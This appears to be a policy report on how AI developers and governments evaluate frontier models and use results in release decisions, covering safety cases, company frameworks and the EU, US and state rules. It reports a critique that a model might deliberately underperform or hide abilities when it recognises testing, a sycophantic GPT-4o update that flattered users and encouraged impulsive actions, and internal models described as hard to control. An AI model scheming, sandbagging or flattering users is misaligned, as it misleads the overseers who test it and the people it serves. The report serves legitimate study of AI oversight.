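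The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day ARIA exercise in October 2024 in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems fail. NIST had not published the results when the article appeared.

NIST has since turned to helping other organisations design their own evaluations. Its August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out a four-stage method that starts from an organisation's own objectives. In September, NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations.

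### Drugs, aircraft and cars

In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) draw three lessons from industries that have tested dangerous products for much longer: tests should track real-world performance, testers should keep improving their measurements, and institutions need the money and authority to do the work. They cite a finding that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with the technology.

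Drug companies test a new drug on cells and animals, then on a few volunteers, then on larger groups of patients, so that a danger they find early harms few people. Monitoring continues after approval because even a large trial misses rare side effects. Reports to a US database helped reveal cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and new dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17.

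AI developers can copy drug regulation's gradual increase in exposure and its reporting of harm. The rest is harder to copy, because a regulator approves a drug for a particular disease, dose and group of patients. Doctors sometimes prescribe drugs for other purposes, but a general assistant has no approved purpose in the first place. A drug also stays the same for decades, while a model does not.

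An aviation authority certifies an aircraft design for use within stated limits of speed, weight and altitude. Manufacturers first run simulations, which put nobody at risk, and then test physical parts and complete aircraft. The structure generally has to withstand one and a half times the greatest load that engineers expect in service. If a wing survives that load, engineers have good reason, based on physics, to expect it to survive a smaller load of the same kind.

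Testing a language model gives no such assurance between test points, as the past-tense trick shows. Airlines also employ trained pilots and keep to the certified limits, whereas anyone can ask a general assistant about anything. The comparison works better for narrow products. A hospital could certify an assistant that only books appointments, and require a new test before letting it discuss symptoms.

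Crash tests are the closest of the three to benchmarks, since every car undergoes the same standard collision and buyers can compare the results. Weidinger and colleagues describe how the car industry first focused on drivers' mistakes, then on protecting the people inside cars, and later, in Europe, on protecting pedestrians and cyclists as well. They cite a US government estimate that vehicle safety measures saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, although crash tests were only one part of that effort.

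A crash test measures a known harm, using a dummy that represents a human body. Evaluators of a general assistant often don't know which harm to look for, and they have no standard user to test it with. Manufacturers can also design a product around a fixed test. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them, which is an earlier and much simpler case of evaluation awareness.

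Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that generative AI is harder to test than most products. Developers design it for open-ended use, the same prompt can produce different answers, and long relationships with users create risks that may change over time. They propose using evidence gathered after one release to improve the tests run before the next. For example, if monitoring showed that AI-written code works but that programmers often misunderstand it, developers could add a test of whether the code is easy to read.

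### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why it believes a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting, and backs up each step with evidence. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the idea in 1965, and other industries later adopted it (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Google DeepMind and Anthropic now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

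*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) divides such a case into claims, evidence and the argument that connects them. In the invented medical example, the main claim might be that the assistant is acceptably safe for adults who ask health questions in English. The company could support it with smaller claims that unsafe answers are rare, that the filter stops most dangerous doses, and that staff will notice and correct new failures within a day.

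The 8 unsafe answers in 4,000 are evidence for the first smaller claim, and the 100 hours of attacks are evidence about the second. Neither is evidence for the third, which depends on staffing and practice drills. The argument must also include a reason to think that last spring's questions are a good guide to next winter's, when more people will have flu. Without that reason, the test result is still true but doesn't support the main claim.

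Safety cases for the most capable models often rest on the claim that a model could not cause a certain harm even if it tried. Google DeepMind made this claim about scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. It relied on tests suggesting that the model lacked sufficient stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of itself and its surroundings). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) sets out a counter-case, an argument that the evidence is inadequate. According to the counter-case, DeepMind had not proved that the model wasn't underperforming on purpose, the situational awareness tests were narrow, and the stealth tests were less independent than their number implied. Its conclusion is that behavioural tests alone cannot justify a release decision with very high stakes.

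Kaur's mathematics supports the point about independence. If a model recognises that it is being tested and follows one strategy throughout, such as hiding its abilities, ten tests may reveal little more than one. Adding more tests of the same kind would then do little to strengthen the safety case.

Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases usually begin too late. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. They want safety cases to start with the design and continue until the developer retires the system. For a language model, this could include changing the training to limit its knowledge of biological weapons. They also found a published outline that gave evidence for the claim of "no risk of novel Cyberattack" but no argument connecting the two.

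This criticism is sound, but aircraft engineers can calculate much of a wing's strength from its design, whereas nobody can calculate from a model's training data how often the model will give dangerous medical advice. Records of careful development would strengthen an AI safety case, but it would still have to rely on test results more than an aircraft safety case does.

Safety cases can also make their writers overconfident. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, worries that writing an argument for safety harms a developer's judgment, and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. Safety engineers use a related term, "paper safety", for documents that merely approve a decision already made. A counter-case partly remedies these problems if its writers are independent, see the same evidence as the developer and finish before the release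 date.

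## How developers use evaluation results in release decisions

Most leading AI companies have written down how they will respond if tests suggest that a model is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a safety framework in 2025. Most of these frameworks are voluntary, and the company that writes one usually also runs most of the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to release the model.

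### From a threat to a decision

A company first describes a threat, meaning who might do what with a model. It then tests whether the model has the capabilities the threat requires, and compares the results with a threshold. If the model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards, and senior staff decide whether these are good enough to release the model.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes these steps for biological weapons. Anthropic considers two threats. In the first, somebody with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, makes a known weapon. In the second, a team with expert support makes a new weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. For each test, Anthropic states what result it would consider notable.

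| Test | Notable result | Mythos Preview's result |
|---|---|---|
| Experts rate the model's help from 0 to 4 (known weapons) | Median of 2 or more | Median of 2 |
| Same ratings (new weapons) | At least a third of experts give a 4 | Nobody gave a 4 |
| Biologists use the model to write a protocol for making a virus | Fewer than 1.8 critical errors on average, out of 18 possible | 4.3 |
| The model completes two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
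| The model answers virology questions with images | At least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.574 |
| Biologists use the model to plan a catastrophe | One plan that is workable and owes much to the model | None |
| The model predicts and designs genetic sequences | Better than 75% of human specialists, or better than all of them | Better than 75%, but not all |

The decision did not depend on any single evaluation result. On known weapons, the model exceeded several of the levels, but the biologists it helped still made too many critical errors. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the threshold, so it applied the safeguards, which include filters that block dangerous requests in real time and controls on who can get an exemption. A company that already has suitable safeguards can respond to an uncertain result by applying them, in which case the strength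 of the filters matters more than the model's exact capability.

Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for new weapons. The experts said it saved them time and summarised published research well, but they found it overconfident, prone to overly complicated plans and unlikely to challenge a bad idea. Anthropic's specialists wrote up these findings, colleagues commented on them, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's framework, made the final judgement.

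### Three company frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The table shows which risks have a threshold in each document.

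| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that works against its developer | Yes | Under study | Exploratory |
| Large-scale manipulation of people | No | No (dropped in 2025) | Yes |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | A corporate governance body |

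The companies also differ in what they require when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model at its "High" level, which could make an existing danger significantly worse, and during development for a model at its "Critical" level, which could create a new kind of danger. Google DeepMind sets alert levels below its critical ones to give staff time to prepare, and it requires a safety case before general release.

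Anthropic used to make the firmest promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of its policy committed the company to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 to separate what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It now commits to delays only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over other developers. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace. That may be right, but under the new policy a bad test result no longer automatically leads to a pause.

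The critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the framework's attention to models that misbehave in internal use. But the review finds that OpenAI mostly doesn't specify how sure it must be that a safeguard works, which makes the framework a weak commitment.

### Whether any societal impact has a threshold

Among the risks for which developers have set thresholds, manipulation comes closest to societal impact. Google DeepMind's threshold covers a model that could cause severe harm by systematically changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI used to have a persuasion threshold, whose highest level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company had stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk.

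OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds this explanation unconvincing. He accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from dealing with its own part.

None of the three companies has a threshold for job losses, bias, inequality or emotional dependence on chatbots, largely because of how they choose which risks to track. According to The Decoder, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new and irreversible. A gradual fall in hiring of young workers would probably not count as irreversible, and economists can't yet measure how much any one model contributes to it. Poor measurement therefore keeps societal effects out of the frameworks, which gives companies less reason to improve the measurement.

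Anthropic deliberately limits its policy to catastrophic risks and addresses other concerns through its usage rules and its research on societal impacts. Both can still influence a release, but neither specifies a level of harm at which the company has promised to act.

### When a model succeeds at every danger test

Many capability tests use tasks that a model would find easy if it were dangerous in a particular way. If a model fails such a task, and the testers tried hard enough to get it to succeed, it probably isn't dangerous in that way. If it succeeds, the test doesn't provide that reassurance, but it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

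Anthropic concluded that its tests of whether a model could automate AI research no longer provided evidence that its models fell short of the danger threshold. Mythos Preview exceeded the level for top human performance on every task in the set, as had the models immediately before it. In one task, the model speeds up a small program that runs on AI chips. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of a person's work, and Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speed-up.

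The threshold requires much more than these tests measure. In the policy's July version, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automating research plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. A model can do a day's well-defined work long before it meets either condition, and Anthropic has no simple test for the levels in between.

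Anthropic therefore relied on other evidence to decide whether Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold. It found that capabilities were improving faster than before, but attributed the gain to causes other than AI-assisted research. It calls this kind of evidence noisy and backward-looking. It also surveyed staff and collected examples of mistakes the model made that its researchers would not have made, evidence it calls subjective and not necessarily reliable. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model.

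Staff opinion has some value, because the people who use a model every day see weaknesses that a short test misses. But employees may have a financial interest in the release, and the programmers in METR's first trial misjudged whether AI was saving them time. A staff survey would be more convincing if the company published the questions in advance, along with the answers that would change its decision.

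The judgement about new biological weapons has also become much less clear, according to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026). In an outside review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR points out that the verdict depended heavily on tests that need many hours of human work. It is harder for a model to reach the top score on these tests than on a list of questions, but they are slow and usually small. For example, Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 critical errors comes from 12 people.

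Companies also revise the thresholds. In April, Anthropic's second biological threshold covered any model that could "significantly help" a capable team. Anthropic admitted that, read literally, this included Mythos Preview and many other models, because they made such teams more productive. It said that it had meant something stronger and would probably change the wording. In May it changed the threshold to cover models that can substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The new wording describes the danger better, and Anthropic explained the problem openly. But companies are supposed to commit to thresholds before they see the results, and Anthropic changed this one after its models had arguably met it.

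### GPT-4o: good test results and a withdrawn update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked helpful. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up.

Before release, the automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the company decided to go by the users' reactions.

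OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen that something was wrong and had changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version.

OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the part of the training that had limited sycophancy. It also concluded that its automated tests were not broad or deep enough, that the live comparison had not measured the right things, and that it should have paid more attention to the testers.

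The live comparison was a particularly poor safeguard because, like the training, it relied on whether users liked the answers. A model that had learned to please people would probably do well in it whether the update had made the model better or worse. The expert testers applied a different standard, so their few vague remarks were better evidence than the much larger amount of user data.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to stop a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative. The harm was not among the risks that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks, so the framework gave no reason to stop the update.

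### Claude Mythos Preview: a restricted release without a threshold

Early in training, Anthropic expected Mythos Preview to be unusually capable. It worried that the model might damage the company's systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use the model widely. Internal use began on 24 February 2026.

Testers found that an Anthropic model could discover and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This ability could help defenders repair software, but it could also help attackers break in. Anthropic decided against a general release and instead gave access to a limited number of organisations that maintain important software, restricting their use to cybersecurity.

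This is one of the clearest examples of evaluation results changing a release, though Anthropic says in a footnote that its framework did not require the decision. The framework has no threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic judged catastrophic risk to be low in the areas that do have one. Anthropic's caution was commendable, but the framework is weak because another company following it could have released the model to everyone after getting the same results.

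Anthropic also expresses an unusual amount of doubt in the card. It reports that late in the process it found mistakes that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities and to trust its monitoring of the model's reasoning too much. It isn't confident that it found all such problems.

### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2: one model with two sets of safeguards

Two months later, Anthropic began to release models of this class to the public in a different way. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the latest example on 9 November. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations in those fields have to apply to use Mythos.

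According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, when a filter flags a question in most Claude applications, Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers it if it is about cybersecurity, and Opus 5 answers it if it is about biology. Developers who build their own products on Fable have to set up this rerouting themselves. The filters also block some harmless work, and Anthropic had to adjust the filters on the earlier Fable 5 to reduce false alarms.

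With this arrangement, a company can release a model that it considers too dangerous to offer without restrictions. But the decision then depends on whether the filters withstand attack and whether the vetted organisations are trustworthy and keep their accounts secure, and tests of the model's capabilities do not measure these things.

Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the higher biological threshold. Mowshowitz quotes some of the evidence from the system card. Participants used the model to work on demanding scientific tasks, including one about viruses that infect bacteria, and expert graders assessed the results. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The corresponding estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Yet no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made subtle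 but frequent errors of judgement.

Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict because he thinks a modest improvement is unlikely to have been decisive, but he wants to know what result would have changed it. He also expects somebody will eventually find a way around the models' typical failures, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

A simple calculation supports his doubt. Suppose a protocol has 18 critical steps, and a model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. With an average of 4.3 errors, the chance of a flawless protocol is:

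(1 − 4.3/18)¹⁸ ≈ 0.7%

If the average falls to 1.8 errors, the chance rises to 15%, and at 0.5 errors, it is about 60%. Steady progress on individual steps can therefore cause a sudden rise in complete successes. Real errors are not independent, and even a flawless protocol is hard to carry out in a laboratory, as the trial with novices showed. But evaluators who count only complete successes would get little warning of such a rise, so the number of errors is the better measure to track.

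The number of errors a model makes can fall abruptly if someone finds a better way to use it. On Anthropic's chip-programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with standard supporting software and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental version of that software. After a release, thousands of people can look for such improvements.

Mowshowitz also rejects Anthropic's conclusion that the model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. He cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. The dispute is partly about how the threshold is defined. In July, Anthropic changed it to require that the overall pace of progress accelerate, not only that progress be much faster than it would be without AI. A company whose research is getting harder could therefore depend heavily on AI to maintain its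 usual pace and still be below the threshold.

### Testing time and late reports

The time available limits which tests can affect a release decision. Six weeks passed between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the publication of its system card. Anthropic ran its expert red teaming and its trials with biologists on an earlier version of the model because these tests took too long to run on the final one. It used automated tests to check that the two versions had similar capabilities. This is reasonable, but it works less well as models approach the maximum score on the automated tests.

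Frequent releases also leave little time for slow tests. Anthropic published the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and their successors came out ten weeks later.

Outside testers often have even less time. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. The *Financial Times* reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 2025) that some testers of OpenAI's models were getting only days, whereas GPT-4's testers had had six months. One of GPT-4's testers said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automation saves time on existing tests, but it is less useful for finding dangers that nobody has thought of.

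Developers have published some safety reports after releasing the model, or not at all. TechCrunch reported in *Google's latest AI model report lacks key safety details, experts say* (April 2025) that Google published its technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after people had started using the model. In the same month, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. Outsiders can't use a late report to object before the release, even though the company may have tested the model on time.

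Evaluation results sometimes change what a company does. They led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, and in 2025 they led several companies to add safeguards against biological misuse. In these cases, the results changed who could use a model and under what conditions, but the companies did not give the model up. It's hard to know how much the tests mattered, because companies rarely publish what they would have done if the results had been different.

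### Models that only the company uses

A check before release does not protect against harm from a model that the company already uses internally. Staff may use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments and help train its successor, often giving it access to systems that customers cannot reach. A model that behaved badly in this setting could do damage without ever being released, and it could also be stolen.

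The developers' frameworks partly cover internal use. Google DeepMind extends its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI's framework includes the risk that a model misbehaves during internal use. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly. It must also report on any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

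These rules leave much to the company's judgment. Anthropic's 30-day period begins when Anthropic decides that the risk is significantly greater, and the model may have been in use for some time by then. Mythos Preview's 24-hour review shows that a company can check a model before using it internally, although a day is only long enough to find fairly obvious problems.

The capability gap between internal and public models can be large. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) cites a post in which Anthropic scored an internal model at 186.3 on its own capabilities index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best publicly available model. Lifland compares the difference to the step from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5.

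Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI think their companies' strongest internal models have become too dangerous to release. The models had been difficult to control in internal tests. Some of these employees believe the companies can solve the problem, while others want training to stop. They are also debating whether future models should stay inside the companies. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could delay its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

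Axios's report is evidence of what employees believe, and it doesn't show how dangerous the models are. But Anthropic uses staff opinion to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it would be inconsistent to count employees' views only when they are reassuring.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Even perfect tests could not determine how much risk a company should be allowed to impose on other people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into planning, risk identification, analysis, evaluation and reduction. An organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, then compares its findings with those criteria during evaluation.

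Safety standards in other industries define risk by the probability and severity of harm, but AI companies have largely relied on capability thresholds, which describe only what a model can do. When Anthropic calls a risk "very low but not negligible", it gives no number, and readers may understand the phrase in very different ways. Many people would call a yearly probability of one in a million very low, and would say the same of one in 10,000. For an attack that would kill ten million people, the first probability means 10 expected deaths a year and the second means 1,000.

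A precise number would be hard to defend because nobody has good data on attacks that have never happened. Ziosi and colleagues attribute many of the open problems to a lack of scientific agreement, and others to a conflict with established risk management or to companies that don't follow practices that experts already agree on. They also note that most risk standards for AI predate general-purpose models. They identify who is best placed to work on each problem, including developers, regulators and standards bodies, but deliberately propose no solutions.

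Companies also consider their competitors' models. If a rival already offers an equally dangerous model without safeguards, a new release may add very little risk. But if each company makes this argument, the total risk can become high even though no single release seems to matter. Anthropic's policy allows this reasoning but requires the company to state the total risk openly. If the argument plays a major part in a decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve the decision.

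Everyone in this process belongs to the company or has a formal role in it, but most of the people a mistake would harm do not. Anthropic promises outside review only if the trust requests it, or if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public version of the risk report leaves out important information. Reviewers get 30 days to comment, and the company may have made its decision by then. Anthropic writes that third parties should ultimately determine which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough.

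## What laws and governments require of evaluations

Most governments that deal with foundation model evaluations leave the release decision to the company. They require or ask the company to test its model, report the results or let officials run their own tests. Only a few can stop a release if the results are bad. The table compares the main regimes as of December 2026. The last three rows are only proposals in the US Congress.

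| Regime | What the evaluation examines | Who performs it | Who sees it | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (binding) and its Code of Practice (voluntary) | "Systemic" risks of very capable models | Developer, usually with outside evaluators under the Code; the European Commission can run its own | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Developer must reduce the risk; Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
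| China's rules for public AI services (binding) | Whether answers meet content rules | Developer or a firm it hires; regulators | Regulators | No public launch |
| US testing agreements (voluntary) | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The centre and the developer | Developer decides |
| US executive order, June 2026 (voluntary) | Advanced cyber capabilities | Federal agencies, in secret | Government; developer where appropriate | Developer can offer the government early access, then decides |
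| White House accord, September 2026 (voluntary) | Whether a company's controls work as intended | Internal team and outside auditor | Committee of the company's board | Company fixes the problem |
| California's SB 53 (binding) | Catastrophic risks | Developer | State officials; summary for the public | No power to block; fines for breaking the disclosure rules or the company's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act (binding from January 2027) | Catastrophic risks | Developer | State officials and the public | No power to block; fines for breaking the rules |
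| UK AI Security Institute (voluntary) | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | The institute | The institute and the developer; some results public | Developer decides |
| FRONTIER Act (not law) | Catastrophic risks | Developers and independent auditors | New federal regulator | Regulator could block the model |
| MONITOR Act (not law) | Whether to approve an advanced model | Under rules from a new federal regulator | New federal regulator | No approval, so no release |
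| SAFE AI Act (draft, not law) | Dangers of advanced models | Government evaluators inside companies | New federal regulator | Regulator could block the model |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its strictest rules for models cover general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and it presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Researchers usually estimate the number like this:

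operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers it adjusts as it learns) on 15 trillion tokens (the pieces of words it learns from) takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is enough for the European rules to cover it, but below the 10²⁶ at which California's law starts. Computing is only a rough guide to danger, so the Commission can extend the European rules to models trained with less of it, and developers can argue that a model trained with more should not be covered.

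Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, including red teaming, and to assess and reduce those risks. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act doesn't specify particular tests or a score at which a model becomes too dangerous.

Much of the detail is in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

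Signatories must examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They decide in advance what risk is acceptable, test the model with thorough elicitation, and go ahead only if they judge that the risk meets their criteria. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or the signatory can't find anyone qualified. Signatories normally report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time of release.

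The company still decides how much risk is acceptable, as it does under its own framework, but it must assess all four risks. OpenAI has to assess manipulation even though its own framework has no threshold for it, and Anthropic has to do the same for cyberattacks, which its framework has no threshold for.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, the AI Office could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed other parts of the Act but left this date unchanged. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, reports that the amendments entered into force on 27 July.

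The Commission can now demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

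The amendments also made the AI Office the only supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The same officials can therefore examine both a model and the chatbot built on it.

Officials will probably use these powers only after a model is released. A developer doesn't need approval to release a model, and officials may receive the developer's report on the day people start using it. They would need time to read the report, ask for more evidence and perhaps run their own tests. If the developer has published the model's weights, a recall order can't undo that.

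### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The AI Act and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* use the term "systemic risk" differently. In the Act, it is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it affects public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products that use the model. One example is the risk that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

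Bengio and colleagues classify that danger as malicious use. They use "systemic risks" for harms that arise when AI becomes widespread in society and the economy. The two they discuss are effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy. These harms can arise even if nobody misuses a model and no model malfunctions.

A developer could truthfully report that it had assessed all four systemic risks listed in the Code without having studied employment, one of the two systemic risks in Bengio and colleagues' report. The two lists overlap a little, since large-scale manipulation, which is on the Code's list, could reduce people's autonomy, the other risk in the report.

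The Act's reference to society as a whole could cover some gradual harms too, and its preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination. But a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Small, old models also associate nursing with women, so a developer could argue that this kind of bias is not a systemic risk.

### Federal testing and the June order

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests some models before release. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it does this under voluntary agreements with major developers and focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI can warn a developer about a dangerous result, but the agreements don't give it the power to forbid a release.

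President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a separate process for cyber capabilities on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models".

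The developer of a covered model can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the White House reviewed the finished framework with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, whereas Goryachev describes them as coming before the later public release.

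Classifying the benchmark keeps its questions out of training data and away from attackers, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the benchmark measures what it is supposed to. The framework was also confidential, and in September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the president to publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government may need to withhold some parts, but argues that the public should know the standards and how the process works. The letter also warns that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

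The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval for new models, but in practice the government may have more influence than this suggests. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes that it creates significant institutions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) goes further, saying that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If that's right, American companies already need informal permission to release some models, under a process outsiders can't examine.

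### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits". Each company promises to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent them from accessing computer systems in unintended ways
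- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems
- have an independent auditor or evaluator check the controls as well
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive the reports

The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

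The auditor also checks only whether safeguards work as intended, which is a narrower question than whether a model is safe to release. Suppose a company designs a filter to block 90% of requests for help with a chemical weapon, and the auditor confirms that it does. Under the accord, the company still decides whether answering the other 10% is acceptable. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) uses the phrase "police yourselves" to sum up part of the accord's terms.

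### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds, assess catastrophic risks and use the results in release decisions. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

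The law also covers models that only the company uses. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A model must also have contributed in one of several specified ways, such as by helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

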